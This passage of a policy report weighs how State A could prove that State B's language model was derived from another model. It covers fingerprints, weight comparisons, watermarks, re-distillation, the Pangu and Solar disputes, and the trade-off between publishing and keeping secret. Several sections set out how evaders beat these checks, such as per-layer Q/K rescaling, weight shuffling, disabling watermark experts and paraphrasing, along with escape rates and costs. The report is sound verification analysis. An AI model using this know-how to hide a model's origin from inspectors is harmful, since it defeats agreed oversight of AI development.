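TrFP, which compares models' internal behaviour, held up much better. Tang and colleagues gave their evaders the whole procedure and withheld only the owner's 200 probe texts. The evaders altered two models, Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, over 1,000 training steps while practising on 200 texts of their own. On the practice texts, the similarity between the altered and original models fell rapidly towards −1, the lowest possible value. On the secret texts, it stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout, so neither model escaped detection. More aggressive attempts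 lowered the similarity on the secret texts only a little further and increasingly damaged the models.

The scores on the practice texts indicate that evasion would be easy if the key leaked. The result with the key kept secret is encouraging, but it rests on two models and one choice of practice material. The evaders practised on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about facts, while the secret texts came from ToxiGen, which deals with toxic language. Evaders who guessed the source and practised on other texts from ToxiGen might do better. A can guard against this by keeping the source secret as well, since TrFP separated related from unrelated models with all five collections Tang and colleagues tried.

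*FIT-Print* (2025), which presents a fingerprint intended to resist false claims of ownership, found that extra knowledge gave evaders little help. None of the evaders had the test inputs, but some knew more than others about the fingerprint. The better-informed attack was slightly more effective and corrupted about 15% of the fingerprint's bits, but the owner could still verify ownership every time.

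Evaders who learned to defeat their own LLMPrint prompts usually defeated the secret ones too, but success on practice texts did not transfer to TrFP's secret texts. A key is valuable only when success in practice does not transfer, and A cannot tell from a method's design whether it will. A also should not assume that a key will protect a method, because *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that bypassed ten published schemes while the models remained useful.

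### Evading comparisons of weights

Weight obfuscation, which disguises a model by shuffling or rescaling its weights, takes almost no computation. *Training Leaves Traces* tests how well several methods of comparing networks work after obfuscation, using 52 pairs of small networks, 30 of them related. The obfuscation changed the networks' outputs by at most 0.0001, so an evader's model would lose no quality.

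The table gives the chance that a related pair gets a higher similarity score than an unrelated pair. This chance is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing. It is 0 when every related pair scores lower than every unrelated pair.

| Method | No obfuscation | Shuffled | Strongly rescaled | Shuffled and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered Residual Signatures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
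| Direct comparison of weights | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Distance between matched blocks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Comparison of singular values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Centered Residual Signatures also kept a perfect score when the evader fine-tuned the networks after shuffling and rescaling them. One older method did equally well throughout, but it has to match up the networks' neurons before comparing them, and it took 76 times as long on small language models.

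Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in models of practical size. When they shuffled the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways at once, directly comparing each model with its original gave similarities of 0.09 and 0.04. TrFP still gave a similarity of 0.997 for both.

Obfuscation has no downside for an evader, so a careful one may use it as a precaution without knowing anything about A's method. Secrecy therefore does little to protect a comparison that obfuscation can break. Publishing Centered Residual Signatures does no harm in this respect, since an evader who reads the paper learns only that shuffling and rescaling are useless.

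One kind of rearrangement would erase the score. *Training Leaves Traces* argues that nobody could apply it to the usual types of language model without changing the model's behaviour, but supports this with reasoning rather than experiments. A should ask its algorithm team to check the claim.

Evaders who know the algorithm can also train a model specifically to lower its score, though this somewhat reduces its quality. In the paper's test, an unrelated network scored 0.084. Lowering a copy's score to about that level increased its error by 1.5%, and lowering it reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. An evader might well accept a 1.5% increase, so publishing the algorithm probably helps evaders here.

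How much it helps with real models is unclear, because the test used a toy network in which each block works on a list of 64 numbers, whereas LLaMA-2-7B uses lists of 4,096. Unrelated models also score much closer to zero at that size, so an evader would have to remove nearly all similarity. Evasion could therefore be much harder than in the toy network, but that needs testing before anyone relies on it.

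### The price of removing a watermark

A watermark is a signal that a developer deliberately builds into a model before release. It cannot help A with a model that B's company developed on its own, but tests of watermarks show in unusual detail what evasion requires.

*WoE Wrote It?* describes a watermark for models made partly of many small sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each word. The developer uses a secret number, the seed, to choose three experts and a quarter of the vocabulary, then trains those experts to slightly favour the chosen words. To test a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model to see where the three experts would have been active, and checks whether the favoured words follow more often than expected. Across eight models, this test detected 92.5% of watermarked texts of about 300 tokens, with a threshold set to flag about 1%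 of texts without the watermark.

The evaders in this study had the model and knew the algorithm, including which experts were eligible, but not the seed. They therefore had to choose at random which eligible experts to disable. The table shows the results for two models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

| Share of eligible experts disabled | Texts still detected (OLMoE / DeepSeek) | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
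|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.8% / 55.2% | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| 75% | 43.4% / 34.8% | 3.5 / 3.8 |
| 100% | 0.8% / 0.7% | 5.3 / 6.0 |

Harmless fine-tuning lowered the two models' scores by 1.1 and 1.3 points, so none of these attempts met the researchers' standard for success. A table like this is more useful to A than a single escape rate because it shows what an evader would have to give up at each level of safety. An evader who needs the best possible model faces a real obstacle, but one who only needs a good model could accept a six-point loss to remove the watermark.

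The evaders also tried to find the three experts by looking for anything unusual in the weights. They tried three signals, and all failed. Even the best would have led them to disable more than 60% of the eligible experts before catching all three. However, the watermark also depends on keeping the original, unwatermarked model secret, because someone who had it could find the experts by comparing the two versions. Developers who plan to publish such a method need to look for hidden dependencies like this, which are easy to miss if they divide the method into only "the key" and "everything else".

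Other attacks needed less knowledge. After 1,000 steps of further training on ordinary text, the developer could still detect 60% of OLMoE's texts and 66% of DeepSeek's. When another model paraphrased the texts, the figures fell to 35% and 57%. A company that runs its model behind a website can paraphrase each answer. Paraphrasing does not help once the weights are public, because examiners can then generate the text themselves.

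### Re-distillation

All the attacks described so far alter an existing set of weights. In re-distillation, the evader instead trains a new model on the first model's outputs and releases only the new model, keeping the old weights and any traces in them private.

Weight comparisons cannot trace a model past re-distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* reports scores for students that learned from small language models of about 30 million weights. These students averaged 0.002 against their teachers, while unrelated models averaged 0.003 and the lowest-scoring true descendant reached 0.855. The escape rate is the same whether or not the evader knows the algorithm, so A gains nothing against re-distillation by keeping a weight comparison secret.

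Some traces in behaviour do pass to the student. *WoE Wrote It?* had each of the two watermarked models, OLMoE and DeepSeek, write 40,000 passages, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an existing model of a different type, on each set. The developer's test detected 79.2% of the texts written by the OLMoE student and 81.1% of those by the DeepSeek student. It flagged only 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from control students, whose teachers had no watermark.

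These rates are for single texts, and an examiner would normally have many. The test would flag about eight out of ten texts from a student of the watermarked model and usually none out of ten from a control student, so the watermark would expose most students of the watermarked model. This is probably close to the best case for detection, because the developer built the signal to be detectable. A company that re-distils its own undeclared model has no reason to watermark it first.

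The students also performed worse than their teachers. Their accuracy was 2.4 and 3.1 percentage points lower, and their perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts their text, was 18.5% and 21% higher. Part of this difference may come from using a different model from the teacher as the student, rather than from the copying itself.

Training each student on about 20 million tokens, seen three times, took roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, about 3,000 times less than the draft agreement's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already a capable model and only had to learn some new behaviors. Moving a large model's abilities into fresh weights would take far more text and computation, and these experiments do not measure how much. For A, this is the most important missing number, because it determines whether re-distillation needs little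 computation or a second large training run that inspectors might notice.

A comparison of weights would link these students to Llama 3, the model they started from, but would not identify the teacher. For that, A would need a behavioural method such as SCOUT, which is based on habits of phrasing. Jang and colleagues tested it on 38 students with between 1.5 and 4 billion weights, directly after distillation. It identified the teacher for 18 of the 19 students trained on mathematical answers and 15 of the 19 trained on conversations. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT never produced a false match.

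The teacher's habits also tend to survive later training. Jang and colleagues followed thirteen public models through successive stages of training and found these habits at every stage after distillation. In the twelve public descendants of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, later training strengthened the resemblance to R1 in seven cases on one set of mathematical prompts and in three on another.

But none of those developers was trying to hide anything. Jang and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to future work, and they found that further fine-tuning can make the original teacher impossible to recover. They warn that failing to detect distillation does not prove that none took place. If the first model was never released and A cannot query it, A also has nothing to compare the student with, regardless of what is published.

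### What the tests leave out

The tests used small models. The graded test of LLMPrint covered descendants of one model with 8 billion weights, and the attacks on TrFP used models with 7 billion and 1.7 billion. The watermark study attacked models with about 7 billion and 16 billion, while the attempt to suppress Centered Residual Signatures used only a toy network. Tests at these sizes are relevant to the dispute between A and B, which is about a model with 8 billion weights. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, where an evader has more to lose from damaging the model but also more resources.

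These tests used academic computing budgets. All the experiments in *Training Leaves Traces* ran on a single graphics card, and the attacks on TrFP stopped after 1,000 steps. The draft agreement lets anyone keep a small unmonitored cluster, which in one week could do thousands of times as much computation as the distillation experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* used, and a government could assign much more.

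Money would also buy skill and persistence. LLMPrint, TrFP, Centered Residual Signatures and the watermark were attacked by the people who designed them, and designers tend to look for weaknesses they have already thought of. A state could employ dozens of specialists for a year to combine several attacks. It could also steal the key or bribe someone who has it, and the figures for evaders without the key would then no longer apply.

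A should therefore treat the published escape rates as a lower bound on what a determined state could achieve. It can estimate the true rate better by hiring testers who had no part in designing the method, paying them for each model that escapes detection, and giving at least one team a budget realistic for a rival government.

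## Publishing the whole method

Full publication means that State A hands over everything it used to accuse State B, so that B's laboratories can repeat the examination and look for mistakes. The closest precedents are the international monitoring of nuclear tests and disputes between companies over copied models.

### What a hostile laboratory would need

Code alone is not enough. A laboratory that hopes to refute A's finding would need:

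- the exact model files that A examined, identified by a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file
- the code, with the software versions and any random settings
- the reference models, with the evidence for each one's history
- the threshold, with proof that A fixed it before scoring B's model
- the error rates, with a list of the models that the method got wrong
- every score A obtained for B's model, including scores from tests that it tried and dropped

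The last item keeps A from reporting only the most striking of many measurements. The package is complete if another laboratory can use it to get the same scores, even when that laboratory wants a different answer.

*modelDNA* comes close to this standard. It publishes the tool's code, its thresholds, and measurements of 37 reference models, and anyone can reproduce the test results offline. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file, which takes about two minutes and no special hardware. A fixed formula determines which weights it reads, so two laboratories examining the same model will measure exactly the same numbers. Third states that lack specialists could run the tool themselves.

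### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community claimed that Huawei had built it from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleged "upcycling", which means copying a model's weights into a larger model made of many experts and then training it further. The paper names six authors, but no institution backs it, and the press treated the six as anonymous.

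Their method needs very little computation. Each layer of a language model contains an attention mechanism with four main tables of weights, known as Q, K, V and O. For each table, the group calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers in the table vary. In a model with L layers, the Q tables give a sequence of L numbers:

σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L

These numbers form a curve when plotted from the first layer to the last. The group rescaled each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated the correlation between the curves of two models. If one model has fewer layers, the method first stretches its curve to the same length.

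The correlation between Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B was 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O. These average 0.927, the figure reported in the news. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked models with a known history. NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same curves as the original. Qwen1.5-MoE, the check most relevant to Pangu, had almost the same curves as the smaller model Alibaba upcycled it from.

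Yoon and colleagues gave no threshold and no error rate. Their comparison included only ten models besides the two in dispute, and several of the ten were from the Qwen family. Even if all ten had been unrelated to Qwen-2.5 14B, the 1/(n + 1) rule used for Centered Residual Signatures would only guarantee a false positive rate below about 9%. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a curve with dozens of points is much weaker evidence than dozens of independent measurements.

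Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found copyright notices of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that it follows open-source licences and marks the code it reuses (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025). That is a reasonable explanation for the notices, but it does not address the weights. Press reports of the denial mention no measurement by Huawei that contradicts the 0.927.

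The accusers' page then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* found that an internet archive still had a copy. A user named sweetsky123 reposted the material with further tests in *LLM-Fingerprint*. One test compared biases, the small numbers that a model adds after multiplying by each of its Q, K and V tables. Qwen models had these biases up to version 2.5, while most other open models had dropped them. Pangu's biases followed nearly the same curves as Qwen's. The page also mentions messages from people who claimed to be whistleblowers on Huawei's team, but notes that nobody could verify them.

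The main technical criticism came from commenters on Chinese forums such as Zhihu, who argued that standard deviations are not enough to show that two models are related. Later evidence suggests this was too sweeping. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that the accusers' method identified 99.2% of the related pairs in LeaFBench, a public benchmark of models with known histories, at a false positive rate of 1%.

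That result is stronger evidence for the method than for the accusation. Zhang and Goldstein note that LeaFBench lacks models made by enlarging a smaller one, which is what Huawei supposedly did. In a version of their paper dated February 2026, they still listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model of "unclear origin".

*modelDNA* draws two lessons from the dispute. People argued for days about a score of 0.927 until somebody showed it next to the scores of unrelated pairs, so the tool prints that comparison beside every score. It also complains that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. This is a little unfair, since both models were open-weight and the calculation takes only a few lines of code. The dispute lacked two things that code cannot supply: a threshold both sides had accepted beforehand and an examiner both sides trusted.

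State A should also deposit the published material in several places that it does not control, because a finding loses credibility if the evidence disappears soon after the accusation, whoever removed it.

### Solar and GLM

In January 2026 the chief executive of Sionic AI, a South Korean company, claimed that Upstage, also South Korean, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model. The charge was serious because Upstage had built Solar for a government programme to develop home-grown models.

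The evidence came from the models' LayerNorm weights. Every layer of such a model includes lists of scale factors, here 4,096 numbers long, which strengthen or weaken the values passing through. Sionic compared these lists with cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. Sionic found a similarity of 0.99 out of a possible 1.

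Upstage responded with a public verification session in Seoul, where it showed its training logs and copies of the weights saved during training. Sionic AI then re-examined its own evidence, and its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that the measure was unsuitable. Developers normally start all scale factors at 1, and most stay positive throughout training. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even if they have nothing else in common.

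Cosine similarity can make opposite patterns look nearly identical. For example, the list (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rises and the list (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) falls, but their cosine similarity is 2.98/3.02, or about 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first corrects this. The lists become (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), and their similarity falls to −1. This corrected measure is the Pearson correlation.

Sionic recalculated the scores with both measures and added two models for comparison. INTELLECT-3 is a known descendant of GLM-4.5-Air, while Phi is an independent model from Microsoft.

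| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known descendant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, an unrelated Microsoft model resembled GLM at least as closely as Solar did. Sionic also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had copied GLM, layers in the same position should have been clearly more alike than layers in different positions, but the average similarities were 0.950 and 0.940, respectively.

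For Solar and GLM, Sionic AI gives 0.99 for the layer where the two models are most alike, and an average of 0.95 over 47 layers with a standard deviation of 0.0012. These numbers cannot all be right, because a single layer at 0.99 would raise the standard deviation above 0.005. The mistake does not affect the conclusion, since the correlation is close to zero in every layer. The scripts are public, so anyone can trace the mistake.

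The re-analysis removes the evidence against Upstage but does not prove that Solar is independent. LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model, and Sionic itself concludes that these weights cannot settle the question. The stronger evidence for Upstage was its training records, which only Upstage could supply. B's company could answer State A the same way if it had kept its logs and saved copies of the weights.

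Openness helped here because Sionic had used public weights and a simple formula, which made the error easy to demonstrate. But it did not prevent the false alarm, which Sionic could have avoided by testing one unrelated model before making the accusation.

### Checking the error rate

As the earlier example of 1,000 models showed, most flags can be wrong when violations are rare, so outsiders need to check the error rate. Suppose A screens 200 models, of which 2 break the agreement, with a method that detects 80% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of the other models. On average it will flag 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 violators and 198 × 0.01 = 1.98 compliant models. The share of flagged models that are guilty is

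1.6 / (1.6 + 1.98) ≈ 45%

A flag from this method is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right, although A could truthfully say that it clears 99% of innocent models. The result depends heavily on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Violators flagged | Compliant models flagged | Share of flagged models that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 89% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 45% |
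| 3% | 1.6 | 5.9 | 21% |

Third states can't tell which row applies unless they can test the method on innocent models they have chosen themselves. A's own figure is not enough, because A selected the reference models and may have adjusted the method until it worked on them. The tests must also be as large as those for escape rates. Showing a false positive rate below 1% takes about 300 innocent models without an error, and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Few governments would run that many tests alone, but they could divide the work if A published the method.

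Publication also lets others apply a second method to the same model. If a second method had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first method's, the models flagged by both would include an average of 1.28 violators and only 0.02 compliant models, so 98% of them would be violators. Real methods often share weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller. For example, two methods that compare attention tables may be wrong about the same models.

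### What open tools can do so far

In its main test, *modelDNA* picked the correct parent for all 13 models with a well-documented parent and flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs. Its developers interpret this as "no errors at this scale", and they are right to be cautious. Zero errors in 107 independent tests would only show that the false positive rate is below about 3%, which corresponds to the worst row of the table above. The pairs also have many models in common, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent tests would.

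The developers also published a case in which *modelDNA* failed. SOLAR-10.7B, an older Upstage model, is a documented descendant of Mistral-7B. Upstage enlarged Mistral from 32 layers to 48, and *modelDNA* reported no match because it cannot align models with different numbers of layers. The result included a note about the mismatch, but an analyst who ignored it could have wrongly accused Upstage of training the model from scratch. A makes the same kind of accusation against B, so B would want to know about such cases.

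Another public method handles this case correctly. The one developed by Zhang and Goldstein, called MDIR, found that SOLAR-10.7B consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, as Upstage had reported. MDIR starts with each model's embedding table, which holds a list of n numbers for every word fragment the model knows. It works in three steps:

1. The examiner takes the word fragments that both models know and calculates the rotation that best lines up the two tables.
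2. A program looks for the reordering of the n columns that most resembles this rotation. The resemblance is a number c, which can be at most n.
3. The examiner calculates how likely such a close resemblance would be if the two tables were unrelated.

For unrelated models the rotation should be random, and the probability of reaching c by chance is then approximately

p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! is the number of possible reorderings, and it corrects for the program having picked the best of them. In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein threw away the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which n is 896, and retrained the model with a different vocabulary. After 1.64 billion tokens c was 94.5, too low to be significant. After 12 billion tokens it was 325.9, and p was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

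A number that small is not the chance that an accusation is false, because it assumes that the embeddings of unrelated models are randomly oriented and leaves out programming errors, mislabelled files and other mistakes. But with the formula, a hostile laboratory does not have to argue about reference models. The laboratory can check the assumption directly by running the method on models it has trained itself.

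MDIR is less useful for proving that two models are unrelated. Zhang and Goldstein warn that a non-significant result does not rule out a relationship, because somebody may have disguised the weights with a more complicated rotation. If A relied on such a result, B could quote this warning in its defence.

Large companies have also released tools, such as Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit, which combines five measurements of a model's weights. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the kit on the Nemotron models of the American company NVIDIA, some of which descend from Alibaba's Qwen, according to NVIDIA's documentation. For each Nemotron model, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184 and counted how many were Qwen models.

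They then repeated the analysis with a separate method, from the company VAIL, that compares models' behaviour. They used a catalogue of 1,159 models and the 100 most similar to each Nemotron model.

| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of similar models, Cisco | Qwen share of similar models, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own base models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
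| Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts. Their results differ for NVIDIA's own base models, which resemble Qwen more than expected in behaviour but not in weights. Chang and colleagues suggest that training data or teacher models may explain this, since NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, but their study cannot confirm it.

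These are group averages and would not support an accusation against any single model. Some Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry had only 7% Qwen models among their neighbours on Cisco's measure, and some had none with VAIL's method. Cisco's rules therefore treat similarity as a reason to investigate, and require official documentation, a check of saved weights or an authoritative third-party analysis to establish descent.

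The study is also a useful precedent for rival states because an American company used its own tool to examine Chinese ancestry in American models. If A publishes a method, B and third states will run it on models from A's companies too. A should test those models first and be ready to explain anything it finds.

### How rivals monitor nuclear tests

Governments already share data and methods for detecting nuclear tests, an area where they deeply distrust each other. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for it, runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Most record seismic waves. Others detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or collect radioactive particles and gases.

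The CTBTO's International Data Centre makes its recordings available to all states that have signed the treaty, along with lists of the events its analysts have located. The treaty's protocol names features that analysts can use to screen out earthquakes, such as an event's depth and the strength of the waves that travel along the surface. The data centre leaves each state to decide whether an event was a bomb test, and states can also use their own intelligence.

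Researchers have also used open data to clear a country of a false suspicion. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists outside the government used public recordings to locate the seismic event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. By November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion.

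As with seismic waves, every government can examine the same open-weight model without the suspect's permission. A group of states could agree on a set of reference models and a standard procedure, have a joint centre publish the scores, and let each government reach its own verdict. Then A would no longer have to persuade anyone that it had chosen fair comparisons.

The comparison fails for evasion. Scientists have known since the late 1950s that a tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and a 1966 American experiment reduced the seismic signal about 70-fold. The idea remained hard to use after it was published, because the tester must dig a huge cavity in secret and any practice explosion may be detected. Someone who wants to evade a forensic method can practise on a computer as often as necessary without anyone noticing. Nuclear monitoring is therefore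 weak evidence that publishing a forensic method is safe, though it is good evidence that rivals can work with open data.

### Evaders read the same papers

The obvious argument against publication is that it teaches evaders what to change. Anyone who reads the paper by Yoon and colleagues, for example, learns that the fingerprint is a curve of standard deviations across the layers. In many models, an evader can double the weights in a layer's Q table and halve those in its K table, because the two changes cancel as they do for neurons. Zhang and Goldstein list this kind of rescaling among the changes that leave a model's behaviour intact. By choosing a different factor for each layer, an evader could give the Q and K curves almost any shape. The method's own rescaling step would not undo this, because it corrects only for a factor that is the same in every layer.

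But secrecy would have done little to protect that method, since careful evaders may rescale their weights anyway. The better remedy is a method that rescaling cannot affect, such as Centered Residual Signatures. Researchers develop such methods by studying how the published ones fail.

Disguising a model can also attract attention. *modelDNA* combines four measurements of similarity. An evader can defeat three of them by rotating the model's weights, but the fourth survives rotation. If the first three show no similarity and the fourth shows a lot, *modelDNA* treats the contradiction as a warning sign, because ordinary training would not normally produce it. The paper does not claim that the tool can withstand an evader who is willing to retrain the model on a large scale.

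The objection is much stronger for tests of behaviour such as LLMPrint. Knowing the method's details, even without the secret prompts, raised evaders' escape rate from about 3% to 83%. A government would lose a great deal by publishing such a method, and there is no evidence that outside scrutiny would make up for the loss.

Like revealing old probes, publishing a method does not weaken cases about models that other people have already downloaded. A can still apply the method to every open-weight model released before its publication.

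### The accused can still say no

The other argument against publication is that publishing the method may not change the accused state's answer. Huawei rejected a finding that it could have reproduced in an afternoon, and China rejected a US advisory in 2026. A government that expects the same response to any accusation it makes may see little reason to give up a useful method by publishing it.

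The two company disputes suggest that publishing a method helps outsiders assess an accusation. After Sionic's accusation, outsiders could check a specific measurement and see why it was wrong. In the Pangu case, they could at least establish that the accusers' method works well on ordinary models and has not been shown to work equally well on enlarged ones. If the accusers had published only their conclusion, the public would have had to choose between believing an anonymous group and believing a large company.

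Neither dispute involved a government, and in neither did an accused company accept a correct finding because it could reproduce the result. There is therefore no direct evidence that openness would make State B admit anything. But A can reasonably hope that openness will make B's denial harder to sustain. If A has published its files, threshold and error rates, third states can ask B which step is wrong and test the answer themselves. Huawei was never asked such a precise question, because its accusers had set no threshold and measured no error rate.

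## Keeping the method secret and publishing only the conclusion

A government that catches a rival breaking an agreement often announces the violation but refuses to explain how it found out. State A could name State B's model, accuse the company of undeclared training, and answer every request for details by saying that it must protect its "sources and methods", the intelligence agencies' term for the people, devices and techniques that supply their information.

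### Why agencies protect sources and methods

Someone who learns how an agency discovered a secret can often stop the agency from discovering the next one. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, describes two cases. In the 1990s Germany released drone photographs from the former Yugoslavia, and Serbian leaders then returned to the mass graves to remove and scatter the evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States won support by publicising its intelligence on Soviet missiles. The CIA warned in a memo the following March that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

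Carnegie and Carson call the political gain from exposing a violation an "incrimination benefit" and the harm from others changing their behaviour an "adaptation cost". A state faces a dilemma only if it expects both. The harm is small if the target cannot change its behaviour, would change it anyway, or will soon learn the secret from someone else.

In forensics, a method's owner can have teams play the evader to estimate how much effectiveness the method would lose once real evaders knew it and adapted. A comparison of weights that simple rescaling already defeats would lose almost nothing. LLMPrint, a behavioural test that uses secret prompts, would lose a lot, so its owner has to choose between letting others check the method and keeping it effective.

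Agencies often try to avoid the dilemma by "scrubbing" a disclosure, or removing the sensitive details and releasing the rest. Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. Other governments often need the missing details to check the claim or investigate further. Also, because the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome, an audience that cannot see the evidence may reasonably suspect manipulation.

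Sharing the method only with close allies does not solve the problem either, because a state rarely has to persuade the governments it trusts. Carnegie and Carson's example is the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The United States might show raw intelligence to Britain and Australia but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

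States can also stay silent for reasons unrelated to their methods. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a rule by making cheating look more common and more threatening. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a government has a valuable technique to protect when it refuses to explain itself.

### What the IAEA's experience shows

Carnegie and Carson propose that states give sensitive evidence to an international body, whose staff would check it and publish only their conclusions. The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia adopted such procedures. American officials, who had long resisted sharing classified evidence, then supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. Escrow would apply the same idea to a forensic method.

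Keeping information confidential can be useful even if a few outsiders get access to it. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation's members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The arrangement still kept the information from almost everyone else.

Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested their theory in *The Disclosure Dilemma* by collecting data on the intelligence that states had given the IAEA and analysing all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They conclude that the better protection caused both changes.

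The first result is plausible, but the evidence has gaps. The archival files Carnegie and Carson deposited with the study come from public collections, such as the CIA's online reading room, and governments do not declassify everything they share. Some of the apparent change could reflect which records have become public.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA also began to rely less exclusively on its own inspections and more on information from others, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington think tank. This makes it hard to separate the effect of better confidentiality from the effect of the agency's greater interest in receiving intelligence. The fall in *suspected* facilities is even weaker evidence, since a state that hides its facilities well does not attract suspicion.

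Carnegie and Carson themselves warn that a vault gives well-informed states subtle power, because they can pass on evidence about their rivals and withhold it about their friends. Some governments never accepted the arrangement. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a demand that the agency disclose the origin of any outside information it used and defend that information in open discussion before the board, so that an accused state could answer. LobeLog found no proof that anyone had fabricated the intelligence on Iran, but considered the distrust understandable.

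### Anthropic's accusations

The United States has already publicly accused Chinese companies of using distillation to train their models. These accusations do not concern treaty breaches, but they show what happens when an accuser publishes a detailed conclusion and withholds most of the evidence.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

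| Company | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Technical data attached to the requests led to specific researchers; the accounts also shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | The data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | The data and the computer systems used pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans |

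Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

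Anthropic said it was publishing its account to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. It published totals, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, but no request records that an outsider could check. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and said some industry partners had seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic also used the article to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which gives a sceptical reader another reason to want the records.

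Even complete records showing that a company's staff sent Claude millions of questions would not prove that the company trained a model on the answers. Some requests make that use likely, such as those asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, but an examiner would have to look at the finished models to confirm it.

### The September 2026 advisory

The American government soon made the same accusation. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reported. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered an April memo on the subject by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. An analyst quoted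 by ASIS International said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

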